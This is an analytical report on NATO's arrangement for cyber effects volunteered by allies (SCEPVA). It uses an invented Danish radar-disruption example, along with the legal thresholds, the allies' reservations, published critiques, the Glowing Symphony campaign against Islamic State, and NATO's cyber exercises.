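An invented example shows how the steps fit together. An enemy has invaded a Baltic ally, and the Council has approved an operation to drive it out. The NATO commander wants aircraft to destroy an ammunition depot behind the enemy's coast. Four radars there feed a command post that directs missile batteries, and the commander wants this network disabled from 03:10 to 03:50. Danish intelligence has had access to the command post's software for a year, but the commander does not know this.

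Under paragraph 3.20, the commander considers SCEPVA when drafting the first planning guidance, before the staff work out a detailed plan. In the next stage, mission analysis (3.21), the staff study the network's equipment, software and user accounts. With the CyOC and intelligence officers, they list the effects they want and the ones they want to avoid, and put the list in an annex to the operation plan.

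The entry in this case might read "disrupt coastal air-defence network, 03:10 to 03:50", and it need not include a method. An effect to avoid might be the loss of a civilian air-traffic radar that shares a data line with the military ones. The staff must also consider whether the enemy might retaliate outside the area of fighting, including against members' home territory.

The staff then develop alternative plans, called courses of action (3.22 to 3.25). One might use a cyber effect against the network, another might use electronic jamming, and a third might bomb the command post. The bombs would also take the network down, but NATO would not count that as a cyber operation. For each plan, the staff choose the signs they will later use to judge success, and the CyOC validates the effects.

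NATO does not define validation. The centre can presumably tell whether an effect makes technical sense and whether the planners have described it properly. It cannot confirm that an ally can deliver the effect unless that ally has disclosed that it can, and no published rule requires allies to do so. The commander then picks a plan, and the staff write the chosen cyber operations into it (3.26).

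The network must also go through joint targeting, the process by which NATO decides what to strike or disrupt, whether by cyber or other means. The staff nominate it as a target, working groups develop the nomination, and boards decide whether to put it on a prioritised list for the whole force (3.40). During this process, NATO checks the target against the law of armed conflict, the Council's plan and the rules of engagement (3.9).

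In a footnote to paragraph 3.9, NATO adds that a national targeting process will probably run at the same time. Danish officers would check the network against Danish rules while a NATO board checked it against NATO's, and approval by one would not bind the other. For the two to run in parallel, Denmark would have to hear about the target before the target list was final.

### Whether NATO asks or allies offer

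Accounts differ on who starts the process. C2COE describes effects "requested by a NATO commander". JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes a similar order, in which the parties share their needs before a decision is made. Renner emphasised the allies, telling a conference that NATO would integrate effects from those "willing to volunteer", according to Breaking Defense (2018). In paragraph 3.32 of the doctrine, NATO says only that SCEPVA, "when authorised", may give the commander more options, which fits either account.

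Both are probably right, but about different stages. Several allies made general offers in public from 2017 onwards, and a commander's request for a particular effect would come later. The order still matters for the particular effect because whoever goes first reveals information. If NATO asks, it reveals which network it wants to disrupt, while Denmark can consider its answer without admitting that it has access. If Denmark offers first, it discloses its access before knowing whether anyone needs it. A government that guards such secrets would presumably rather wait for NATO to ask.

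However, NATO warns commanders to allow time for the wait (3.40). If Denmark had not already been inside the command post's software, a request made a week before the raid would probably have come too late.

NATO has not published who delivers a request to national governments, or whether the request goes to every ally that has made a general offer. In the example, the CyOC asks Denmark, and Denmark agrees.

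### Denmark's operation, NATO's raid

NATO asked only for a result, so the Danish operators, who may never leave Copenhagen, choose the method. They could crash the command post's software, which is fairly simple but gives the crew an obvious fault to repair. Or they could withhold the radar data while the screens appear normal, which is harder to build but harder to notice. They must also end the effect at 03:50. According to NATO, designers can make an effect temporary and reversible, and can sometimes leave that choice open until after the code is in place (2.6).

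Danish ministers and lawyers must decide for themselves whether Parliament gave the necessary consent when Denmark joined the NATO operation, or whether ministers need to return to Parliament for it.

Meanwhile, NATO's staff coordinate the outage with the aircraft and any jamming, and check that no other operation will interfere with it (3.35). NATO encourages participating nations to contribute to a shared picture of cyberspace but does not require it (3.36), so the staff might not learn that a second ally was reading the same command post's messages. NATO may also have to restrict the planning of sensitive cyber operations to a few people (3.1), so some officers preparing the raid might know that the air defences will be down without knowing who is responsible.

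If fog delays the aircraft by an hour, someone has to ask the Danish command whether the outage can be delayed too. Under paragraph 3.39, cyber staff should stay in constant contact with the relevant command about SCEPVA so that they can update the plans.

Afterwards, the staff try to judge whether the operation worked. If the Danish code cut the links to the command post, the radars would have kept transmitting, so NATO's sensors might have recorded nothing unusual. If the aircraft returned safely, the outage may have protected them, or the missile crews may have been slow. NATO acknowledges that complexity and secrecy can make cyber operations hard to assess (3.38). Denmark could probably tell the staff whether the operation worked, but only by explaining part of what it did.

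The table sets out what each side would know in this example, assuming that Denmark shares as little as possible.

| Step | What NATO knows | What only Denmark knows | How Denmark can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The effect it wants, the time and the purpose | That it has access to the command post | Block the whole operation in the Council, or keep quiet about its access |
| Targeting | Why NATO considers the network a lawful and useful target | How the target fared in the Danish review | Reject the target under national rules |
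| Request | Denmark's answer | The reasons for the answer, such as a wish to keep listening | Decline, with or without an explanation |
| Preparation | The expected result and its timing | The software flaw, the code, the route into the network and any test results | Withdraw the offer |
| Execution | What its own sensors and pilots observe, and whatever Denmark reports | Whether the code ran as intended | Withhold the final order, or end the outage early if the design allows |
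| Assessment | Whether the raid succeeded | Why the code worked or failed, and whether the access survives | Decline to share its findings |

These points of refusal follow from the rule on command, though NATO does not list them. A commander with no authority over the Danish team cannot order it to proceed at any stage, even at 03:09 with the aircraft on their way. The resulting risk to the pilots has become one of the main disputes about the arrangement.

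### The law that the contributing ally must follow

An ally that conducts a cyber operation on NATO's behalf must follow international law and its own national law (3.3), even if NATO has approved the target.

The operation first needs a lawful basis. NATO recognises three for its own operations: self-defence, a UN Security Council mandate, and an invitation from the state where the operation takes place. Whether a cyber operation needs one depends largely on whether it counts as force.

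Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. A cyber operation could cross either threshold if a bomb with the same effects would (paragraph 3.6). Relevant factors include interference with critical infrastructure, how severe and reversible the effects are, how quickly and directly they follow, and how invasive they are (paragraph 3.7).

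A forty-minute outage that damages nothing would normally fall short of both thresholds. But this one clears the way for bombers, so under the doctrine it could count as an armed attack. However mild the outage, Denmark would need the same justification for it as for the air raid, which in this case is the collective self-defence of the invaded ally.

Allies interpret the thresholds differently. ComplexDiscovery reports that most treat an armed attack as graver than a use of force, while the United States does not distinguish between them. On the American view, any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. The United States might therefore consider it lawful to help a victim by force when other allies did not.

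Under paragraph 3.15 of the 2020 doctrine, a state that comes to a victim's defence must also assess for itself who was responsible. This is easy when tanks have crossed a border. But after a cyberattack carried out through hired hackers, an ally might accept that helping would be lawful in principle and still refuse because it doubted the evidence against the accused state.

Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict limits the choice of target and method. The command post is a military objective, but the data line also serves civilian air traffic control, making it what lawyers informally call a dual-use object. The Danes could attack it only if it qualified as a military objective and the expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the military advantage (3.10). Their code would be unlawful if they could not aim it at a specific military objective or control its effects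 (3.12). NATO can assess the target, but only Denmark has seen the code, so NATO cannot complete the review alone.

It is less clear whether the outage itself would be an "attack" of the kind that triggers these rules. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, allies that have published positions reserve the word for operations reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Allies have not settled whether data alone can be the object of an attack. Denmark might conclude that pausing radar data for forty minutes was not an attack, but it would still have to consider the harm that could follow if civilian controllers lost track of an airliner.

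In paragraph 3.13, NATO leaves it to each contributing state to apply the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and neutral states. If the Danish operators routed their traffic through a server in a neutral country, Denmark would decide whether the law allowed it. Another ally might decide differently, and the NATO commander might never learn that the question had come up.

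### Countermeasures on behalf of a victim

NATO expects many cyber operations to fall below the thresholds of force and armed attack, which leaves the victim with weaker remedies. Suppose a hostile state's hackers shut down Estonia's tax system for two weeks without hurting anyone. Estonia might not be able to claim self-defence, but it could take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is allowed as a proportionate response to another state's unlawful act, to make that state comply with the law. For example, Estonia might disable the servers the hackers were using.

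If Estonia lacked the skill to do this, it might ask Britain. Whether Britain, or NATO as an organisation, could lawfully act on Estonia's behalf is, in NATO's words, "an unsettled area of the law". The doubt arises because the right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, which is Estonia. The UN Charter provides for collective self-defence but not for collective countermeasures. The UN's International Law Commission left the question open in 2001, when it set out the rules on state responsibility.

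Allies have disagreed about whether states that were not directly injured can join in the response. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said in 2019 that they could, and France's armed forces ministry published the opposite view the same year. The main argument in favour is that a right to respond is worth little to a weak state that lacks the means to use it. The argument against is that states could pursue their own quarrels in a victim's name. A dispute between two countries could then draw in several more, each relying on its own reading of the evidence.

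An ally can give some kinds of help without settling the matter. It can repair Estonian networks with Estonia's consent, or answer the attacker with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. It can also act inside a foreign network if it believes the operation breaks no rule, because it then needs no special justification. Britain is freer than most allies to do this because of a legal view it recorded as a reservation to the NATO doctrine.

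### The recorded reservations

Two allies had recorded specific reservations when NATO issued AJP-3.20, though NATO says its list may be incomplete. Britain objected to the idea that a cyber operation can break international law simply by breaching another state's sovereignty. It accepts that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system, but does not think current law contains a specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention, meaning coercive interference in another state's internal affairs.

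Most allies, by contrast, treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can violate, according to ComplexDiscovery. They would probably agree that physical damage on another state's territory violates it and that a negligible effect does not. The disagreement with Britain matters most for operations in between, such as wiping a server in a country that has no part in the conflict. A commander might get such an effect from Britain when another ally with the same skills would have to refuse on legal grounds.

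The British reservation also makes the doctrine weaker evidence of the allies' legal views. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020), from the US Military Academy at West Point, treated AJP-3.20 as expressing those views, alongside the statements of individual governments. Few allies had published anything else at the time. ComplexDiscovery reports that 17 allies had issued national positions by early 2026, and that a 2024 EU declaration covered ten more. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published none. The national statements are better evidence of what each ally would consider lawful, though they vary a good deal in detail.

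The United States entered five reservations. Four concern terms and classifications, including the doctrine's use of "effects" and its failure to count space as a separate domain. In the other, which matters more in practice, Washington expected NATO to bring the text into line with the alliance's senior manuals and warned that American personnel would otherwise use US joint doctrine to overcome the differences.

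Denmark has a similar rule. In NATO operations, Danish forces apply the cyber doctrine published by the Royal Danish Defence College alongside NATO's, and the Danish doctrine takes precedence where the two conflict. In the invented raid, the Danish operators would therefore follow their own doctrine wherever it conflicted with the commander's.

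## Objections raised since 2019, and the replies

David Bailey, senior national security law adviser at US Army Cyber Command, set out the main military objection to SCEPVA at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 19 November 2019. He thought volunteered cyber effects were a good idea, but pointed out that the NATO commander would not have command and control over them. He expected it to be "difficult to achieve that level of coordination that we're used to", according to C4ISRNET, an American defence news site.

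Commanders usually settle clashes between parts of an operation by giving orders, such as telling the artillery to wait if the aircraft are late. In the hypothetical raid on the coastal depot, the commander could only ask the Danes to reschedule the radar outage, and their answer might depend on a minister in Copenhagen.

Massimiliano Signoretti, a legal officer at the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, raised two more difficulties at the same event. A commander might lack the confidence to approve and use a capability that belongs to someone else, and it might be hard to protect the contributing nation's confidentiality. NATO cannot easily fix both, because the details that would give the commander confidence are the ones the contributing nation wants to withhold.

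Putting the Danish team under NATO command would solve Bailey's problem, because the commander could order the outage for 04:10 instead of 03:10. It would leave much of Signoretti's problem unsolved. If the enemy had updated the command post's software the evening before and the Danes had lost access, an order would not restore it, and a commander who knew nothing about their method could not have judged how likely such a loss was.

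### Days, weeks or two years

In an earlier white paper, *NATO Joint Air Power and Offensive Cyber Operations*, NATO's air power centre (JAPCC) saw a strong argument that NATO must be able to request offensive cyber effects, since defensive measures alone might not protect the networks that air operations depend on. In June 2022, with the mechanism for requesting them in place, JAPCC published a complaint about its speed by Jan Kallberg, Todd Arnold and Stephen Hamilton of the US Army Cyber Institute.

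Researchers writing in 2022 saw two obstacles to relying on Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). Help could take too long to arrive, and allies were free not to give it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February suggested to them that future wars would move fast, and they thought that asking for help under SCEPVA and waiting for an ally to decide would take "days, or even weeks".

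They also argued that collective defence assumes an obligation to provide cyber capabilities. This overstates what the treaty requires, because an ally that sent tanks but kept its cyber operators at home would still meet its obligation under Article 5.

Their remedy is for pairs of allies to agree before a war which cyber tools they will hand over on request. The allies would grade each tool on two seven-point scales. The scale for "expected cyber effect" runs from publicly known tools to highly specialised ones that exploit an undisclosed flaw. The scale for uncontrolled spread runs from tools that exploit a flaw most owners have already fixed to worms that spread without anyone clicking. In their example, state X agrees to give state Y tools against air defences up to level 5 for effect and level 3 for spread. When war comes, Y asks for the highest level and X delivers the best match it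 has.

The scheme would save negotiating time but create a serious risk. Under SCEPVA the contributing ally keeps its tool, whereas under this scheme it gives the tool to another ally and has to trust that ally not to lose it. A commander would also learn less from the effect scale than its name suggests, because it mostly measures how rare and specialised a tool is, so two level-4 tools might do quite different things to a radar. Allies could perhaps keep their tools and agree in advance on kinds of effect and a deadline for answering requests, but this is not part of the proposal.

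Agreements made in advance would not shorten the technical work either. The U.S. Air Force's *Chennault Event #3* puts the usual lead time for deliberately planned offensive cyber operations against strategic targets at around two years. SCEPVA does not oblige allies to start work before NATO asks, and an ally that waited until then might not be ready before the war ended, however quickly its ministers approved the operation.

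It is also unclear how many allies would volunteer. *Counterpunch NATO must take the offensive*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, says that "few step forward while others free ride", because many allies regard offence as legally or ethically off limits. Dewar had named nine contributors in August 2019, but three months later experts cited by C4ISRNET put the number both willing and able at about half a dozen. Calling the rest free riders is a little unfair, since an ally without an offensive cyber unit may be contributing a brigade.

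### Less coordinated than nuclear weapons

Mikkel Storm Jensen, a Danish army major with a background in intelligence analysis, gives the fullest explanation of why the problem is hard to solve. His paper *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* compares how NATO coordinates four kinds of military means.

NATO coordinates conventional forces most closely. It sets goals for the forces members should develop and evaluates those they pledge, so planners know long before a war roughly what they will have. Members sometimes act on their own, as when Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system in 2019 and when the United States suddenly announced in June 2020 that it would withdraw 9,500 troops from Germany. Jensen takes the strong reactions to both decisions as a sign that allies firmly expect coordination.

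NATO began considering how to coordinate defensive cyber work in 2002, and members now routinely share response teams and information about threats.

The nuclear-armed allies keep control of their own weapons, but even unclassified sources describe the weapons' potential effects and delivery systems, including the German Tornado aircraft that could carry some of them. NATO can therefore include the weapons in its defence and deterrence plans.

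NATO does not coordinate which offensive cyber capabilities its members develop or buy, and Jensen thinks it probably does not know what they have. Members can volunteer offensive cyber operations to NATO only through SCEPVA. In *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (2026), Crowther, a retired American colonel who once advised SACEUR, writes that NATO works with allies to track capabilities, so its staff might know more than Jensen supposed. But he mentions this alongside a service that helps allies deal with malicious cyber activity, so he may mean defensive capabilities.

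NATO coordinates cyber tools less than nuclear weapons because a leak does more damage to a cyber tool. An enemy who learns which flaw the tool exploits can repair that flaw, whereas knowing a missile's range doesn't remove the need to stop the missile and may even deter an attack. National control cannot explain the difference, since governments keep control of both.

### Five reasons for secrecy

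Jensen attributes the lack of coordination to five characteristics of offensive cyber tools. These characteristics apply mainly to what he calls advanced tools, which are tailored to a particular target or depend on extensive intelligence.

First, tailored cyber tools work only if they stay secret. An air force that meets stronger defences than expected can send more aircraft if it is willing to lose some, but extra force does not help a cyber tool once the defender knows which weakness it uses. If the weakness is an employee who tends to open a certain kind of fake email, the enemy can easily retrain or remove that person. Each additional ally who knows about the plan therefore adds to the risk of exposure.

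The second characteristic is uncertainty about what the tool will do. Engineers can test a bomb on a model of a bunker, and satellite images might show if the enemy adds concrete to the real one. But a changed password can defeat a cyber tool without any outward sign. Pilots who depend on the tool cannot judge that risk without knowing how the operation works.

The tool might also do too much, and could harm a third country, escalate the conflict or break international law as another ally understands it. The legal positions allies have published help planners predict an ally's legal view, but not what its code will do.

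The third objection is that a cyber operation can disrupt spying on the same network, and this is harder to manage when the spying may be another ally's. The two allies could avoid a clash only by telling each other where they are spying. Jensen expects them not to do so, and to accept that one ally's operation may end another's spying.

Fourth, allies may want to use the same flaw for different purposes. Suppose Norway and Britain have each found the same flaw in a widely used industrial controller. Norway uses it to stop the pumps at a fuel depot. The enemy then repairs all its controllers, and Britain can no longer carry out the attack it had planned on a naval base. Bombs don't create this problem, because dropping one doesn't disable the others. AI might ease the problem by making new flaws easier to find.

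The last characteristic is that others can reuse the tool. The United States and Israel allegedly used the Stuxnet malware to sabotage Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. By September 2010, criminals had adapted parts of it to attack third parties. A contributing ally ought therefore to warn others about the software flaw it has used, but doing so would reveal something it wants to keep secret.

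Jensen also cites the 2017 attacks WannaCry, which paralysed several British hospitals, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies across the West. These examples are weaker because the attackers used tools that the NSA had lost. They show the danger of storing such tools, a danger that exists whether or not an ally offers an effect to NATO.

Jensen treats four of the five characteristics as consequences of the fifth, secrecy, so they are not really independent reasons. If allies became willing to share details, all five would weaken together. Even with complete openness, though, a pilot relying on a cyber operation could not be sure it would work, because the enemy might have changed a password that morning.

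### Who bears the risk

An ally with a useful cyber operation can share its details, offer only its effect, or act alone. The table follows Jensen's account of the risks.

| What the contributing ally does | Risks to that ally | Risks to the other allies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its methods and target with the allies concerned, or at least with the most influential | A leak could ruin the operation and expose intelligence sources, and NATO may still decline | Smaller, because they can examine the operation before accepting it |
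| Offers only the effect, through SCEPVA | NATO may decline | The effect may fail, or be unlawful in their view; they may lose access for spying, or a tool saved for another target; others may reuse the code; the conflict may escalate |
| Acts without telling NATO, or after NATO has refused | Its allies may not forgive it | They face the consequences without having agreed, and the operation may draw them into a conflict |

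SCEPVA thus moves much of the risk from the ally that knows most about the operation to those that know least. But the contributing ally still takes more risk than Jensen emphasises. Even if Denmark tells its allies nothing, the attack may alert the enemy and end Denmark's access. Denmark also remains formally responsible for the legality of the attack.

Whether an ally tells others about its operations depends partly on its size. Jensen suspects that the United States expects to act without asking, or to be forgiven afterwards. Denmark would hesitate to act alone. It would also find it awkward to refuse if Washington asked for details, because it would often be helping mainly to earn American goodwill and strengthen the American security guarantee. It would probably try to tell only the Americans. SCEPVA may therefore let a small ally keep secrets from most of NATO, but not from the United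 States.

American influence has limits. Jensen notes that Germany, Britain and Denmark were slow to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their telecommunications networks, despite American pressure.

### How far the argument holds

Jensen relies on public sources about a subject that governments keep secret, although he checked his findings with practitioners, including General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also says he took the difficulties to their theoretical extreme. His study explains why allies would want to withhold details, but it is weaker evidence of how much they withhold in practice.

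He also assumes that states act rationally in their own interest, which fits poorly with signs that they classify even ordinary tools. Jensen attributes this partly to habit, since the cyber units are often run by intelligence services that have kept secrets for centuries.

Jensen expects two things to loosen the secrecy. As cyber operations become routine, regular armed forces may take over the ordinary tools and share them as they share other equipment. A severe crisis could also make governments more willing to disclose details, especially if only a few allies needed to know. When he finished the study in 2022, he thought the Russian invasion of Ukraine might already have had that effect. But he expects advanced tools, which a commander would most likely need against a well-defended network, to stay outside NATO's coordination.

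CEPA, by contrast, calls the aversion to offensive operations "political, not technical". The two explanations call for different remedies, since leaders could change a policy at a summit but could not make a secret flaw safe to share. Both are probably partly right. Political reluctance helps explain why some allies have no offensive tools, while Jensen's argument concerns allies that have them and keep the details secret.

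### The campaign against Islamic State

Some of the best public evidence about sharing cyber work with allies comes from an American operation outside NATO. In November 2016 US Cyber Command began Operation Glowing Symphony against Islamic State's media arm, as part of a coalition campaign in Iraq and Syria. Cyber Command's operators got into administrators' accounts on hosting sites, deleted files such as battlefield videos and changed the passwords to lock the owners out, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*.

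The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained six U.S. Cyber Command records under freedom of information law and released them in January 2020. In a briefing dated 22 November 2016, Cyber Command (2016) described a proposal to pass allied partners "aim points", the specific things to hit. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) explains that partners sometimes had better access to a target, or less restrictive laws at home.

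Critics usually cite differences between national laws as a weakness of SCEPVA, but in this case the differences gave the coalition more options. They would do the same for NATO if one ally could lawfully act when another could not.

The briefing was less certain on how to avoid clashes. It asked whether the partners' own checks would be good enough, and how Cyber Command would protect its interests and those of other American agencies. It recommended a written agreement with allies on deconfliction, meaning the checks that stop one operation from disrupting another.

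Cyber Command had at least as much trouble with its own government. Each mission required an assessment of the intelligence that might be gained or lost, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a plan, according to the command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. When other agencies objected, the dispute went to the defence secretary and then to committees of senior officials, who changed the plan.

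*How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) quotes a former official who called part of the dispute "a classic debate of collect vs destroy". Officials also had to consider whether disrupting the propaganda would undermine allies' efforts to gather information quietly. This was an example of Jensen's third characteristic. The operators had needed nothing more sophisticated than stolen passwords. If agencies of one government found the problem this hard, separate governments with no common superior should expect more trouble.

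The American cabinet also argued about whether to warn allies, particularly Germany, before disrupting services hosted on their territory. The hosting sites were spread across about 35 countries, many of them American allies. According to SC Magazine's *Report Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret Operation Glowing Symphony*, silence could harm later cooperation, but a warning increased the chance of a leak. An ally can therefore have a strong interest in a cyber operation even if it neither contributes nor depends on the result, because the server may be on its territory.

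The coalition nevertheless carried out the operation. After 30 days, U.S. Cyber Command judged that coalition forces had executed the initial mission as planned, and rated only two of the tasks it evaluated below "green". In its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, the command said the deconfliction processes with other American agencies had "worked well", although in November it had called such processes too immature. Practice under pressure seems to have improved them quite quickly, but the command complained that the rules still restricted regional commanders who wanted cyber support.

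Jensen uses this campaign as evidence that over-classification hampers coalitions. The records only partly support this, because the best-documented delay came from disputes within the American government.

Cyber Command's documents on its operation against Islamic State's media are also an imperfect guide to NATO. Cyber Command was evaluating its own work, and it admitted that the full effect was difficult to assess. A diagram of its plan refers to action by partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries have decades of practice in keeping each other's secrets, but most NATO members are outside the group.

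The most relevant part of the campaign was the support that the task force behind Glowing Symphony gave to fighting on the ground. That role remains almost entirely classified, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents which shed new light* (2020). The one partial public account comes from a former commander of the task force, who described an attempt to disable Islamic State command posts without bombing them. The operation succeeded, but planning and coordination took weeks, as C4ISRNET reported, which is at the slow end of what Kallberg and his colleagues feared for NATO.

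### The case for command without control

NATO's cyber officers presented national control as part of the arrangement from the start. In AFCEA's *NATO's Answer to Cyber Warfare*, an interview for a military communications magazine, Renner said allies had decided against making the Cyberspace Operations Centre a full cyber command and preferred to begin with something smaller and more nimble. Lewis added that NATO would integrate what capable and willing nations provided, "but under their national responsibility".

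This division of responsibility appeals to NATO as well as to the contributor. If Danish code unexpectedly shut down a hospital, the other allies could say that Denmark had chosen the method and run the operation. Jensen doubts that they could distance themselves so easily, since critics could still hold the rest of NATO politically responsible.

Jensen still judges SCEPVA favourably, as a pragmatic way to ease a dilemma that NATO cannot resolve for now. He says NATO concedes in its doctrine that SCEPVA is not the most effective way to use the allies' combined offensive potential. But it allows staffs to train, develop procedures and eventually use cyber effects in operations without waiting for governments to agree to share their secrets.

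NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, in its May 2026 paper on SCEPVA, defended the arrangement more confidently than Jensen, who regards the missing information as a drawback that NATO has good reason to accept. The centre denies that the arrangement is a flaw at all "when it comes to Command and Control", and calls it an adaptive response to the realities of sovereign cyber capabilities. It places SCEPVA in the context of multi-domain operations, where some of the effects a commander combines will presumably always belong to someone else.

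Bailey never suggested that the allies had given up command by accident, and a deliberate choice can still have serious drawbacks. Much of the disagreement comes from what SCEPVA is compared with. It gives a commander less than a battalion under operational control would, but more than the commander would get if GCHQ or the Danish intelligence service stayed out of NATO operations altogether. The second comparison seems more realistic, because there is no public sign that those governments would have put such services under a NATO officer.

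Commanders can also limit how much they depend on a volunteer. Jensen expects allies to look for an alternative, such as a conventional attack, when a failed cyber operation would seriously harm them. In the invented raid, NATO could send enough jammers and escorts to reach the depot even if the radars stayed on. If Denmark then shut the radars down, the flight would be safer, but the planners still could not send fewer aircraft.

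## The mechanism since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

NATO does not appear to have announced any cyber operation that an ally volunteered under the arrangement. *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Klimburg for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes who would probably carry out such operations and what they might target, but gives no example of one.

This silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Britain has published more than most countries about how it approaches cyber operations, yet *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" about the operations themselves. The book reports this lack even though its funder was the National Cyber Force, which Britain created in 2020 to run these operations.

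A better reason to think the mechanism has rarely been used is that NATO has had few occasions to use it. Volunteered effects normally have to support a Council-approved operation, and NATO has not joined the war in Ukraine. Allies help Ukraine in cyberspace through other channels, such as the Tallinn Mechanism, which the Council mentioned in a July 2025 statement. If an ally has attacked Russian military networks on Ukraine's behalf, it probably did so as a national operation outside SCEPVA.

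Klimburg, writing for CSIS, says NATO has developed the mechanism further since 2022, but he does not specify how. He also describes a step that the 2020 doctrine leaves out. SACEUR sends a request through the Cyberspace Operations Centre, which matches it with an ally, and that ally then coordinates directly with SACEUR. If this is right, the centre either knows roughly what each ally can do or has to ask them one by one.

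The list of requests is classified, but Klimburg expects them to resemble conventional missions, such as attacks on command posts, on troops and supplies moving towards the fighting, or on infrastructure far behind it.

NATO discloses few details about SCEPVA. In early 2026, Allied Command Transformation asked industry for ideas for cyber experiments and published its answers to companies' questions in *RFI-ACT-SACT-26-26-Cyberspace Warfare Development and Experimentation Campaign* (2026). One company asked which failures of deconfliction worried NATO most in SCEPVA scenarios, and suggested clashes of timing, place or authority. NATO replied that the answer was too highly classified to give. Another asked whether allies could authorise each other in advance to carry out operations if communications broke down. NATO said it would discuss that only with a company it had selected. An ally that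 gave such an authorisation would give up some of the control that SCEPVA protects. However, the idea came from a company, so the exchange doesn't show that NATO is considering it.

### What allies have rehearsed

Allies practised integrating a volunteered effect at the Cyber Coalition exercise in 2018. The 2025 exercise seems to have concentrated on defence. It ran from 28 November to 4 December, with about 1,300 participants from 29 allies and seven partner countries, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025* (2025). The partners included Ukraine, Japan and South Korea. Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* reports that Greece, Luxembourg and Montenegro were the only allies that did not take part.

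About 200 participants in NATO's cyber defence exercise worked at a cyber range in Tallinn, and the others joined from their own countries. The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise* calls it the largest ever, but the previous year's exercise was about the same size, judging by the figures in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Enhancing NATO's Collective Cyber Resilience* (2024).

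The organisers wrote seven storylines involving attacks on targets such as power plants, fuel depots and commercial satellites, all kept below the threshold for Article 5. A national team might notice odd entries in its fuel-distribution logs, then have to find out from other countries whether the cause was an accident, a crime or a hostile state. Brian Caplan, the American naval officer who directed the exercise, told The Record that it was about "nations helping nations, and the stronger helping the weaker".

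None of the public accounts mentions an offensive effect. NATO's communications and information agency calls Cyber Coalition "a predominantly collaborative cyber defence exercise" (NCIA, 2025), which allows for some other activity. The agency adds that participants tested cyber capabilities as part of operations across several domains. Those tests could have included a volunteered effect, but there is no public evidence that they did.

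An exercise for the headquarters that requests cyber effects would be a more natural place to rehearse SCEPVA. In May 2025, Steadfast Deterrence trained SACEUR's headquarters and US European Command together for the first time, with about 4,800 people and all 32 allies taking part. The general in charge said it gave NATO a chance to test how it would use cyberspace and space, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025* (2025). SACEUR's staff may have practised asking allies for cyber effects there, but NATO's account does not mention it.

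Crossed Swords, an annual exercise, trains participants in offensive operations. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, they come from more than 20 countries, some outside NATO, and combine cyber operations with physical ones. Commanders and lawyers train alongside the technical teams. The exercise gives operators from different countries practice in working together, but SCEPVA also requires a commander to rely on a team that does not disclose its methods. An exercise in which everyone works on the same practice systems may not reproduce that problem.

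In the summer of 2026, NATO Allied Command Transformation invited bids for an AI-assisted tabletop exercise on cyberspace operations, with work due to run from about the end of August to the end of the year (*Request for Proposal for AI-Assisted Tabletop Exercise (TTX) Framework for Cyberspace Operations*). A tabletop exercise could show what a commander does when an ally refuses a request, without anyone having to reveal a real tool. NATO has not said publicly whether it plans to use the exercise for that.

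### Voluntary help for an ally under attack

NATO has been more open about defensive help. In 2022, a cyberattack hit Albania's national information infrastructure, and Albania and other allies blamed Iran. According to NATO, the Council condemned the attack and expressed allied support for strengthening Albania's defences.

At the Vilnius summit in July 2023, the allies launched the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability (VCISC), a standing arrangement through which allies can voluntarily help a member that is under cyberattack. They also agreed to work more closely with private cyber companies, as The Brussels Times' *NATO deepens cyber defence effort amid threats to critical infrastructure* (2026) reports.

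It took almost two years for VCISC to be tested in an exercise. *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* (Alatalu, 2025), a policy paper from an Estonian think tank, dates the first test to April 2025. According to Fiorenza, the first larger exercise to include VCISC was Cyber Coalition, in November and December that year.

VCISC and SCEPVA both rely on national experts rather than NATO staff, and neither obliges an ally to help. The table compares their publicly known terms.

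| | Defensive help through VCISC | Cyber effects through SCEPVA |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | An ally under cyberattack | The commander of a NATO operation |
| Where the work takes place | Presumably on the victim's networks, with its consent | On networks that NATO has no permission to enter |
| Who has most to hide | The victim, whose helpers may see its weaknesses | The contributing ally, whose methods could leak |
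| Role of the Council | Unclear from public accounts | Normally has to approve the operation that the effect supports |
| Can an ally decline? | Yes | Yes |
| Known rehearsals | April 2025 and Cyber Coalition 2025 | Cyber Coalition 2018 |

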